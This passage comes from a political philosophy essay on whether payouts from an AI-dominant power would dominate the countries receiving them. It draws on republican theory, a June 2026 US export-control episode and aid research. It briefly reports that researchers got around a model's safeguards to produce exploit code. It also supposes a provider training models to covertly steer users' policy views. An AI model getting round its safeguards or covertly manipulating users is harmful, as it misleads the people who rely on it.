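Pettit and Gädeke both look for an agent who holds the power. Mark Rigstad objects that this is too narrow. He argues that Pettit treats peoples as more separate than they are, expects too much of self-sufficient states, and recognises domination only when an identifiable agent imposes it, deliberately or through neglect. The editors' introduction to the essay collection *Domination and Global Political Justice* also describes domination as both a personal relation and a structure within which people hold power over each other.

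Suppose ten companies in five countries sell AI services, and none could do a customer country much harm by leaving. The country might still have to accept the industry's usual terms on prices and data, because it cannot run its hospitals or tax office without the services and every seller asks for much the same. On Pettit's view, nobody dominates this country, though he accepts that some structures make it easier for agents to dominate others and that dismantling these is often the first thing to do. Rigstad's objection is less pressing when there is a hegemon, since everyone then knows who holds the power, but it becomes important again if the hegemon offers to limit itself. A government could sincerely give up the right to cut off a customer, and the customer could still have nowhere else to go because it depends on that government's chips, technical standards and trained engineers.

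### Equal power or a world state

Wood concludes from the republican theory that a strong country dominates its weak neighbour even if it is inclined to leave that neighbour alone. He thinks this can be remedied only if all countries become about equally powerful or all live under an authority that can enforce their rights.

Wood thinks equal power between countries would not prevent domination. One old proposal was to give each country forts, which are useful only for defence. Wood replies that countries protected by forts could more safely send their aircraft and tanks abroad. Research on defending computer networks is also useful for attacking them. Even a country that nobody could invade might give in to a trade embargo, or to a large company that makes small countries bid against each other. Making countries equally powerful would mean breaking up the large ones, and doing that against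 people's will would itself be domination.

Wood also thinks a voluntary league of the kind Immanuel Kant proposed would not be enough. Its members could leave at will and could not force each other to do anything, so strong countries would behave well only by choice. That leaves a very limited world state, which would protect each country's sovereign liberties, prevent extreme poverty, let countries contest its decisions and otherwise leave them alone. Wood suggests that NATO members could start it by pooling their armed forces, and that their neighbours would then want to join for protection.

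Wood is also the most critical of gifts among these writers. He argues that aid from a single country puts the recipient under that country's power, even if the donor means well. Aid from several countries is better, but they could all stop giving it. A poor country can negotiate as an equal only if a body in which it has a say guarantees the aid.

This is too strong as a claim about all aid. A country that earns 100 a year and receives 1 would lose about 1% of its income if the aid stopped, and would hardly need to grovel for it. A country that earns 100 and receives 200 would lose two-thirds. Wood's argument is much more convincing about the second country, and a theory of domination ought to account for the difference.

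Paley's objection also applies more strongly to Wood than to any other republican here. If only a world state makes countries free, no country has ever been free, and small countries already have every complaint against their large neighbours that they might have against an AI hegemon. A world state with the only serious army would also be hard to check. Wood relies on courts, protests and the media to do this, but it's not clear why they would restrain a world state if they can't restrain a hegemon.

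Pettit's standard is less demanding. He thinks weaker states can get adequate protection by organising together and upholding international rules, and that we may have to settle for an approximation. By this standard, a small country with several allies and trading partners can be reasonably free today but lose that freedom if one power pulls far ahead of everyone else. This makes it more useful for judging payouts, because it lets us distinguish the world before hegemony from the world after it.

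### States or persons

Kolodny thinks republicans should object to subordination rather than domination. Subordination means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains the view, I may be your subordinate because you have power over me, because you have more power than I do over other people, or because others show you more regard for no good reason. Somebody also has to register the difference, for example by using the greater power, welcoming it or submitting to it. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can rank above and below one another in this way, so calling a person inferior to a state or a company is a kind of category mistake.

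If only subordination matters, a country has no valid complaint about being subordinate to a hegemon, and its citizens have one only against particular people. A minister who has to flatter the head of an AI company might have such a complaint. But most citizens would never meet anyone from the hegemon, and Kolodny thinks subordination arises only in genuine relationships. He doesn't deny that being subject to an alien power may be bad, but he thinks inferiority is the clearer and more serious wrong.

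Pettit answers that a collective can make plans and carry them out, so it can hold power over people even though it doesn't outrank them. If a local council can discriminate against one neighbourhood, the residents have a grievance even though a council is not a person. This seems right, since few people who fear a foreign army care whether its government counts as their social superior.

Pettit is willing to assume, with Kolodny, that dominating a collective matters because of what it does to the individuals in it. In his 2016 article he had already written that he saw nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. He objected to outsiders partly steering a state because its citizens then no longer fully control the government that makes laws for them.

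This agreement makes the complaint easier to defend, because nobody has to believe that France or Ghana has feelings or interests apart from those of its people. It also makes the complaint less serious, since citizens of a dominated country, unlike slaves, can usually still choose their jobs, friends and opinions. How much they lose depends on how much control the outside power has over the laws they live under. A hegemon that could dictate only their country's tariffs would take much less from them than one that could dictate what their schools teach.

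### Paying the ruler or paying the people

Suppose the country with an income of 100 is an autocracy whose ruler collects 20 in taxes, his only revenue. If the hegemon pays 200 a year into his treasury, taxes fall to 9% of his revenue. He then needs his subjects' cooperation much less, and they have more reason to seek his favour, since he decides who gets a share of the 200.

On Pettit's account, this ruler has no claim against the hegemon, but his subjects do. Gädeke would say that the subjects have a complaint against both the ruler and the hegemon. She takes the idea of multiple domination from the philosopher Rainer Forst. It describes people living under rulers who work with outside powers and are partly controlled by them. If the subjects overthrow the ruler, the new government will inherit a budget that gets ten-elevenths of its money from the hegemon.

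The hegemon might offer to pay only if the ruler holds elections. Gädeke warns that elections imposed by outsiders often strengthen the elites already in charge and take the main economic questions out of politics. The hegemon would also judge whether the ruler had met its conditions. If the ruler loses power in a real election, republicans should still count that as a great gain for his subjects, because it frees them from him. But the country would depend on the hegemon as much as before.

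Paying citizens directly would bypass the ruler. If one unit is a billion dollars and the population is 10 million, average income is \$10,000 and the payout adds \$20,000 per person. With that money, people can afford to leave a bad job or a violent husband, so by Lovett's measure of exit costs they are much less dominated by others in their own country. A ruler would also find it harder to buy their loyalty.

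But direct payments would make each citizen depend on the hegemon personally. It could stop paying one journalist or one rebellious province and keep paying everyone else. Gädeke distinguishes international domination, in which the victim is a state, from transnational domination, in which the victim is an individual across a border. Direct payments add transnational domination without ending international domination, because a government that wanted to defy the hegemon would have to ask each voter to risk \$20,000 a year. Voters might well refuse, even in an honest election. They would still fail Price's test, because they would have no voice in the legislature that could end their income.

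One remedy is to make the money hard to withdraw. Gädeke wants institutions to secure funds for aid, so that no people depends on the goodwill of donor states or their citizens, and she wants recipients to be able to contest how donors run the aid. Pettit agrees that poor and oppressed peoples have a right to assistance, but he thinks the donor country's citizens must authorise the use of their taxes, since otherwise the aid is "coerced and involuntary philanthropy". Gädeke replies that a right to assistance means little if enjoying it depends on someone else's will.

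The two demands may be compatible when the sums are small, since voters can authorise a long-term commitment and then leave it alone. They are harder to combine when the payment is two-thirds of the recipient's income. Recipients are at the mercy of the hegemon's voters if those voters can cancel the payment at the next election. But if the voters can't cancel it, they lose control of part of their own budget, and republicans believe they should have that control too.

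## What power would an AI hegemon keep over the countries it pays?

Even if the hegemon's voters could never cancel the payment, the hegemon would keep other ways to hurt the countries it pays. It could cut off their access to its AI models, refuse to sell them chips or computing time, and undersell their industries until they close. Its armed forces and hackers could overpower theirs. It could spy on their citizens, shape what those citizens believe, and write the technical rules that everyone else must follow. A payout reduces none of these powers. The United States, which is not a hegemon, used its power to cut off access to AI models in June 2026, and this is the best evidence so far of how such a power works.

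### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the flaws. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body to join.

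On 9 June Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, to selected partners, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, to the public. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

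Lutnick's letter justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

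On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a response to a government request and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. The request would have been hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

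Also on 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made "many changes" in talks with the administration before the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

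Some allies waited much longer. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order explains only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic were also negotiating what the access would cover.

### Anger in Europe

Shortly before G7 leaders were to meet in France to discuss AI, the order seemed to confirm many Europeans' long-held fear that Washington could turn off American technology they depended on (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier objected to discrimination against trusted partners and challenged anyone to find a more trusted one than Europe. In France, the conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, and the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital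 colony of the U.S." According to The Decoder, some researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

The United States has already caused people abroad to lose access to digital services. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of a US executive order. A French judge at the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, can no longer use American digital services.

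In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that it was wrong to talk of a kill switch aimed at Europe. He points out that the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody. It then used export controls, which sort people by nationality, because no other legal tool was ready. The resulting order was a strange security measure because it covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. However, Americans lost the models too, so the order was a poor way of singling out Europeans.

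Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, since one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models from the whole world. He is probably right about the government's motives, but on Pettit's republican account, domination depends on whether anyone could check that decision, whatever the motives.

### Who could check the order?

Americans could challenge the order through Congress and the courts. Members of Congress questioned it in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The company had a reasonable case, judging by Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, because a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

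None of this restored access within 90 minutes, and Lutnick lifted the controls before any court had stopped him. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not need to formally approve such an order. So the power worked despite its doubtful legal basis, because the company complied before the arguments began. Users abroad had even less recourse. They could complain in public, and their leaders could raise the matter with President Trump at the G7, but they had no vote and no seat in the talks that ended the dispute.

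Lutnick's letter of 30 June also reserved his power to bring back the licence rule if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. This power fails Lovett's test because no effective rules constrained it, and Pettit's because foreign users had no control over it.

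The episode is weaker evidence about how much harm this power can do. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few people can have come to rely on it. Some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine, although ENISA lost its promised place. European politicians, who don't depend on payouts from Washington, loudly denounced the order, which suggests they still pass Pettit's straight-talk test.

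The order also has a republican defence, since unrestricted access to a model that makes it much easier to break into banks and hospitals may not be one of Pettit's sovereign liberties. But Pettit expects international rules to settle that question, whereas in June one government decided it by private letter.

### The other levers

Cutting off chip sales hurts a country more slowly than withdrawing a model. A country that runs an AI model on its own machines can keep running it after the hegemon stops selling it chips, but it cannot easily replace chips that fail, serve more users or train a better model. A country that rents computing power from a foreign cloud company is more exposed, since the company can end the service at once. Putting the data centres at home helps only a little. The French council thinks this may give France something to bargain with but would not stop Washington from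 ordering American firms to cut off their services. A country that has sold its AI programme also could not restart it without a supply of chips.

A hegemon can also gain power over a country slowly, and in a way that looks friendly, by underselling its producers. Suppose a country's factories make a medicine for 10 a dose, and the hegemon's automated factories sell it for 2. Patients gain, and the hegemon has not interfered with anyone, because it has only added an option. After some years the local factories close and their engineers find other work. If reopening the factories would take three years, the hegemon now has the power to interfere, because it can threaten to withhold the medicine for that long.

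Military superiority gives power even if the hegemon never mentions it, because a government that would lose any war has to consider how far it can safely provoke the winner. AI also gives the hegemon a less obvious power over other countries' computer security. Anthropic's first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and the same skill is useful to attackers and defenders. A hegemon with the best model could break into another country's power grid, or it could just withhold the model while criminals or third countries attack that country with one almost as good. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the code of most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

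The way companies deliver AI makes surveillance possible. When a ministry uses a model over the internet, its questions pass through the provider's computers. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can catch people trying to get around the safeguards. That is a good reason, but keeping the data means that the provider, or a government able to compel it, could read what foreign officials have been asking.

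Persuasion is harder to detect. A provider could train a model to recommend its own country's suppliers, or to make some policies look less workable than they are. Pettit would count this as interference. There was no sign of it in the June dispute, but a provider that knew it could do this unchecked would already dominate the countries relying on its model.

A company may refuse to go along with its government. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters. Foreigners can take some comfort from the refusal, but they had no part in it and can't count on another.

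The hegemon can also set the rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 aims to make American AI the world's "gold standard" and to have allies build on American technology. The June settlement is a small example. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Programmers in Nairobi and Lyon got a more restrictive product because Anthropic had negotiated with the US government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

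### A promise that costs nothing to break

The hegemon could promise not to use any of these powers. The promise would be worth most if breaking it would hurt the hegemon, for example because its partners could stop trading with it. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage can break its word without consequences, and some AI researchers think a lead in AI could also remove the economic consequences.

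Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, describes a default future in which American companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The United States might then produce 99% of world output. Today it produces about a quarter, and the other countries together produce about three times as much as it does. In Davidson's scenario they would produce about one-hundredth as much as the United States, so if they all stopped buying American goods and services, the country would lose sales worth at most about 1% of its output.

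The 99% figure illustrates economic dominance and is not a forecast. If output in the rest of the world stayed constant, the American economy would have to grow almost 300-fold to reach that share. But the point about leverage doesn't require a share that high. At 90%, all other countries combined would still produce only a ninth as much as the leader.

Davidson thinks that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have real leverage for now, because the United States needs them to beat China in the AI race. They supply chips and other parts of the AI supply chain, and they can offer military and diplomatic support. He proposes that they threaten to side with China if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. The threat loses force as the United States pulls ahead, and by the time it has superintelligence, it may be able to dominate without its allies' help. A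 payout agreed during the race might therefore fall due when the hegemon no longer needs the countries it promised to pay. Davidson looks for ways to bind the hegemon in advance, including an AI that would refuse to help it crush other countries.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about citizens and their own rulers in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments that live on oil revenue often invest little in their people because they don't need a skilled and contented population to get rich. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect everywhere. Once machines do the work, governments and companies would lose a selfish reason to keep people educated, healthy and free.

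A rich country has selfish reasons to care about other countries because it buys what their workers make and sells to their consumers. Those reasons weaken if its machines can make everything more cheaply and its own economy is by far the largest market. Some recipients might still have minerals, land or useful harbours to offer, but not all would. Losing the incentive doesn't have to mean losing the benefit. Norway's government treats its citizens well even though oil makes it less dependent on their work, but they can vote it out if it neglects them. Foreign recipients couldn't vote out the hegemon, so they would depend on it staying generous.

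### When dependence would be mild

Davidson also describes how things could go better for the rest of the world. To make steel, for example, AI needs mills, workers, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Developers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value they create, and competition between AI companies selling similar products might push prices down. If AI adds 100 units of value to the world economy, developers keep 20, and three-quarters of the rest goes to people outside the United States, then those people receive 60.

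This is a strong reply to the fear that AI will leave other countries poor, at least until robots and better models replace the mills' workers and experts. It is a weaker reply to the fear of domination. The 60 units arrive only while access continues, so the more a country gains from AI, the more it stands to lose from a cut-off. The developers would lose customers too, which gives them a reason to resist an order to cut off access, but Anthropic had that reason in June and complied anyway. Price competition does not protect a country if all the competitors answer to one government. ENISA had OpenAI's models by September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), but in late June Washington was restricting OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time.

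Open models offer better protection. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so anyone with enough chips can run the model no matter what a foreign government decides. The protection then depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible futures using two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier, and the other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The four scenarios are Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap and is the closest to hegemony. In it, one company or a few hold systems that others can't copy, partly because they have learned to stop rivals from training cheaper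 models on the outputs of better ones. The American lead over China grows quickly, and Washington has the means and motive to ration access, even for allies.

Faster AI progress would make a country's dependence more severe, even if open models never fell further behind in time. Suppose that open models are always six months behind the best models, and that the ability of the best models, on some useful measure, doubles every year. A country that loses access to the best models can fall back on an open model about 70% as good. If ability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag leaves it with a model 25% as good.

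On this measure, dependence on American models was moderate in mid-2026. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A cut-off is an expensive nuisance for a country that can wait that long, but much worse for a hospital under attack this week.

Cheap open models are mainly a reason to doubt that there will be a hegemon. If they stay close to the frontier, the leader can't become a hegemon through its models alone, though it might through chips, robots or weapons. A payout could weaken the protection open models offer, because its purpose is to get other countries to stop competing. If every country able to build a rival model took the money, nobody outside the hegemon would publish better open models, and the existing ones would fall further behind each year.

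## Why would the payment not cancel the dependence?

Rich countries usually depend less on others than poor countries do, and republicans have no reason to deny that a payout could make its recipients freer in this respect. A country whose income rises from 100 a year to 300 can build hospitals, train engineers and pay extra for a second supplier of things it used to buy from one. But republicans also ask who decides whether the payout continues.

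According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only ways to make someone less of a master are to curb his arbitrary power or to make his subjects less dependent on him. A payment of 200 a year does not curb the hegemon's power, because it gives the recipient no vote in the hegemon's legislature and no way to block its decisions. (A share that carried votes would be a different kind of transfer.) The payment can therefore help only by making recipients less dependent on the hegemon, but it tends to make them more so, even though it may well reduce their dependence on other people.

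### Pullman's town

In the early 1880s the industrialist George Pullman built a town in Illinois for the workers who made his railway cars. The houses had indoor plumbing and gas, school was free up to the eighth grade, and there was a park with a lake. Most working-class families lived in far worse conditions. In return, Taylor recounts in *Donation without Domination*, Pullman banned alcohol, sent inspectors to check that homes were clean, and limited what people could say and print. He allowed only one church, which he owned, and charged so much rent that it stood empty except for a few years when the Presbyterians used it.

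Taylor treats the good conditions as a kind of charity, since Pullman gave his workers more than he had to. But those conditions also made the town harder to leave, because a worker who fell out with Pullman could lose a house with plumbing as well as a wage. That gave workers one more reason to put up with the inspections.

Pettit wrote in 1997 that someone who desperately needs a rich benefactor's help will be "disposed to placate them at any cost". A country with an income of 100 isn't desperate when it signs. It is more like a skilled worker who could live elsewhere but moves to Pullman for the plumbing. But its position can change later.

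### One more thing to withhold

A hegemon that dislikes a country's new data law can already threaten to cut off the country's access to AI models or chips, and the deal would let it threaten to stop paying as well.

If the hegemon stops paying because of the data law, it replaces the option "pass the law" with "pass the law and lose 200 a year", which is interference on Pettit's account. Stopping a gift is arguably not interference, because it only puts the recipient back where it was. But the country gave up its AI programme in exchange for the payout, so the hegemon would be keeping what it bought while withholding the payment.

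A larger payment can give the hegemon more power, because the country loses more by refusing its demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher McCammon thinks that dominators have the power to make refusing worse than complying. Suppose the hegemon pays the country 200 a year and would stop if the country refused to buy software from its firms, at an extra cost of 5 a year. The country would agree. It would also agree to demands that cost 50, and even if all the demands together cost 190, it would still be 10 better off than without the payment. The hegemon could therefore take back most of what it gives without ever missing a payment. If it paid 400, it could demand twice as much.

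The hegemon would also take a risk by carrying out the threat. It paid the country to stay out of the AI race, and a country that stops receiving the money has a strong reason to restart its programme. This risk could deter the hegemon for the first year or two, but the deterrent weakens as the country's engineers leave, its equipment ages and frontier AI advances.

### What a cut-off would leave

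In the first year, the country has 300 with the payout and 100 without it. A cut-off would put it back where it began.

Over the next ten years, the government spends the payout at home. This pushes up wages and prices, so exporters that have to sell at world prices begin to close. Other firms lose customers to the hegemon's automated factories, and the engineers who worked on the AI programme emigrate. The country's own income falls from 100 to 40. Most people hardly notice, because with the payout the country still has 240, and every payment has arrived on time.

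| | Income with the payout | Income after a cut-off | Share of income left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Ten years later | 240 | 40 | 17% |

If the payments stop after ten years, the country is left with 40 a year, less than half of the 100 it had before it signed. It loses the same 200 as it would have in the first year, but losing 200 hurts more if it leaves you with 40 than with 100. A common way to allow for this is to measure losses by the logarithm of income. On that measure, the loss is ln(300/100) = 1.10 in the first year and ln(240/40) = 1.79 ten years later. The exit cost has risen by 63%, although the hegemon has kept its word throughout.

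But the country might have become poorer even if it had refused the deal. Suppose cheap imports from the hegemon would have reduced its income from 100 to 70 anyway. Then the payout caused only the further fall to 40, and a cut-off leaves the country 30 worse off than if it had refused, not 60. If the imports alone would have reduced its income to 40, its income after a cut-off is no lower than if it had refused.

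Even in the first year, a cut-off might be worse than it looks. People are loss averse: they mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025), an article about workers who might lose their jobs, infers from this that an income can keep people out of poverty and still leave them afraid of a big drop. In 2022, unemployment insurance in the rich countries of the OECD replaced on average 65% of the take-home pay of a single, fairly low-paid worker, and 78% in Denmark. A country that lost its payout would keep only 33% of its income in the first year. By then it may have hired teachers and promised pensions based on an income of 300, so its ministers would not see a return to 100 as going back to normal.

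The country could protect itself by saving. If it saves 100 of the 200 each year and earns 5% on its savings, it has about 1,258 after ten years. That yields 63 a year, so if the payments then stop, the country has 40 + 63 = 103, slightly more than before the deal. During those ten years it spends between 140 and 200 a year instead of 100. This is a good reply to the exit-cost argument, since a disciplined government could use the payout to end its dependence on the payments. But the hegemon would have to allow it, voters would have to accept saving half the payout, and the savings would have to be somewhere the hegemon can't reach.

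### What aid has bought

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to countries that serve for two years and can't be re-elected immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid each developing country received between 1946 and 2001 when it had a seat with what it received when it didn't. They found that a seat brought 59% more aid on average.

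This could have innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or a country whose influence is growing might win both seats and aid. So Kuziemko and Werker used the number of New York Times articles about the Security Council to separate busy years from quiet ones. In the quietest third of years, members got practically no extra American aid, and in the busiest third they got nearly 170% more. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. Aid also returned to about its old level almost as soon as a country left the council.

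The study measured aid but not votes, so it shows that the United States paid more when votes were valuable, not that the money changed any votes. Yemen's case suggests that a country could lose aid for voting against American wishes. Yemen refused to support the resolution authorising force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States cut aid to Yemen. Other countries could see that the same might happen to them.

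Sending the money through an international body doesn't necessarily help. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid from the UN also rose by about 53% for Security Council members in the busiest years. The increase seems to have come mostly from the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence.

The most worrying finding for AI payouts is how quickly aid fell when a country left the council. A country on the council had something the United States wanted. A country with an AI programme also has something the hegemon wants, the power to compete, but it gives this up in order to be paid. A few years later it is in the same position as a country whose council term has ended, yet it expects payments to continue for decades.

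A payer can also stop paying for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipients. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a freeze on American development aid. By March, his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the government had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and on 1 July the agency closed. The recipients had not done anything to provoke this, so pleasing the payer would probably not have saved them. Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues (2025) projected in the medical journal *The Lancet* that cuts on this scale could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. They based the forecast on how many deaths the aid seems to have prevented in the past, and other donors or the recipients' governments might fill part of the gap.

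Aid on this scale was a small part of the American budget, but it kept many people abroad alive. A payout from a dominant AI power could likewise matter far more to the people receiving it than to the power paying it.

Wiaterek and Snoeij see AI benefit-sharing as a form of soft power, like foreign aid. They think it could affect the world order more than aid does, because middle powers are less able to provide AI than aid. A country that falls out with one aid donor can often turn to another, but it would have fewer alternative suppliers of frontier AI.

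### Why republicans want people to have money

Republicans often support giving people money. Like Lovett, Pettit has argued for a basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, because it helps people stand up to those they would otherwise depend on. It goes to individuals and not households, so a wife doesn't need her husband's permission to have it, and nobody has to convince an official that they deserve it. Some republicans would also write it into the constitution, so that a change of government couldn't easily take it away.

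*Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (Lovett 2016) argues that republicans should care as much about poverty abroad as at home. People who can't otherwise feed their families may reasonably put themselves under someone else's power, for example by working in a sweatshop or by working illegally in a rich country. Inequality matters too, because people whose neighbours are doing well come to expect more and may accept more domination to keep up.

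His argument gives republicans a serious reason to accept even a badly designed payout. The payout would free many people from employers and landlords they deal with every day, while putting their country at the mercy of a distant government that may rarely bother them. If the aim is to reduce domination overall, as Lovett holds, a very poor country might be right to take the money. The case is weaker for a comfortable country with a real AI programme to lose. Inequality also counts against the payout, because if all its neighbours have signed and tripled their incomes, a country that would prefer to stay out may find it hard to refuse.

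Republican theorists acknowledge that a state paying a basic income could become a new master, and they rely on elections and the constitution to prevent this. Recipients of an AI payout have neither safeguard, so the money can free them from the hegemon only if they can keep it after a dispute with it.

Taylor instead thinks charity does not dominate poor people if many donors compete to help them, because poor people can then leave any donor who makes unreasonable demands. Pettit made a similar concession in 2012. The town of Pullman had no such competition, because Pullman kept other charities out. Taylor wants the state to subsidise charities, tell poor people what help is available, and stop donors from colluding.

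Rival leaders in the AI race could give smaller countries some protection of this kind by competing for them as clients. But a hegemon has no rival of its own size, and its payouts are meant to prevent one from appearing. There is also no world government to stop donors from colluding. Other countries could offer aid, but they could hardly match 200 a year if their own incomes were about 100.

A country that could do without the money might still depend on the hegemon for other things. Critics of basic income point out that people who lose their jobs lose status and, in some countries, health insurance as well as wages. Similarly, a country that breaks with the hegemon might lose access to the hegemon's best AI models, newest medicines and military protection.

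### Four ways to pay 200

The form of a payout affects how much it increases dependence. It can change all three factors Lovett considers, which are the exit cost, the balance of power and how arbitrary that power is.

Suppose the hegemon can pay 200 a year in four ways. It could make a yearly grant. It could sign a treaty promising the country 2% of the hegemon's income of 10,000, with nobody to enforce it. It could set up a fund of 4,000 in the country's name that earns 5% a year and stays in the hegemon's jurisdiction. Or it could hand over the 4,000 in assets that the country can keep safe on its own.

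| | What the country loses in a quarrel | Balance of power | Hegemon's power over the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | All 200 | Hardly changes | Decides every year |
| Unenforceable treaty share | All 200 | Hardly changes | Has a public rule it can break |
| Fund in the hegemon's jurisdiction | All 200 if frozen | Changes a little while the country can use the fund | Faces its own courts |
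| Fund the country can secure | Nothing | Shifts somewhat towards the country | None, short of seizing it by force |

The grant is the worst of the four, because it stops unless the hegemon's legislature acts. The treaty is slightly better. Everyone knows how much the hegemon owes, so it can't quietly pay less, and breaking a public promise may embarrass it. But under Lovett's theory, rules must reliably constrain power, and the treaty works only as long as the hegemon cares about embarrassment. If the hegemon's income doubled, the share would pay 400 and the country would have more to lose.

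If the money comes from a fund in the hegemon's jurisdiction, payments continue unless the hegemon acts to stop them, and the country can sue if it does. This could protect the country if the hegemon's courts are independent and open to foreigners, but the protection might not survive a serious conflict. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about \$300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Many people think they were right, but the freeze showed that a state can suddenly lose the use of money it owns.

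A fund that the country can secure removes the exit cost of the payment. Even if its own income had fallen to 40, the country would still have 240 after a quarrel. It would also own wealth equal to 40 years of its original income, so this payout comes close to power-sharing.

This last option has two difficulties. One is where to keep the assets. If the hegemon produced 99% of the world's output, as in Davidson's scenario, most of the companies and machines that earn 5% a year would be inside its borders. Gold in the country's own vault would be safer but would earn nothing. Power stations and factories at home might be a good compromise if they could run without the hegemon's parts and software.

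The other difficulty is that the hegemon wants to be sure the country won't take the 4,000 and restart its AI programme. A yearly grant gives it a way to punish cheating, and a secure fund doesn't. It could pay in instalments over ten years, so that each side risks only a little at a time, or make the fund larger in return for inspections. So some of the power that republicans object to would help enforce a ban that the recipient might have good reason to accept. Inspections and an agreed penalty would also enforce the ban, while leaving the hegemon much less discretion than a right to stop paying at will.

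The same choice arises when the hegemon gives technology instead of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, compare two inventions. In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, so women could benefit only by hiring the family. In 1959 the carmaker Volvo let anyone use its new three-point seat belt for free, so other carmakers could fit the belts without staying on good terms with Volvo. A hegemon that published the recipe for a new drug couldn't easily take it back, but one that shipped the pills each month could stop at any time.

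Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They think people probably also have a right to a say in how the technology is governed, but they treat that as a separate claim. On their view, a payout would be something people are entitled to, not charity. But the hegemon could meet the material claim in full and still keep all its power.

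### If the hegemon is certain to pay

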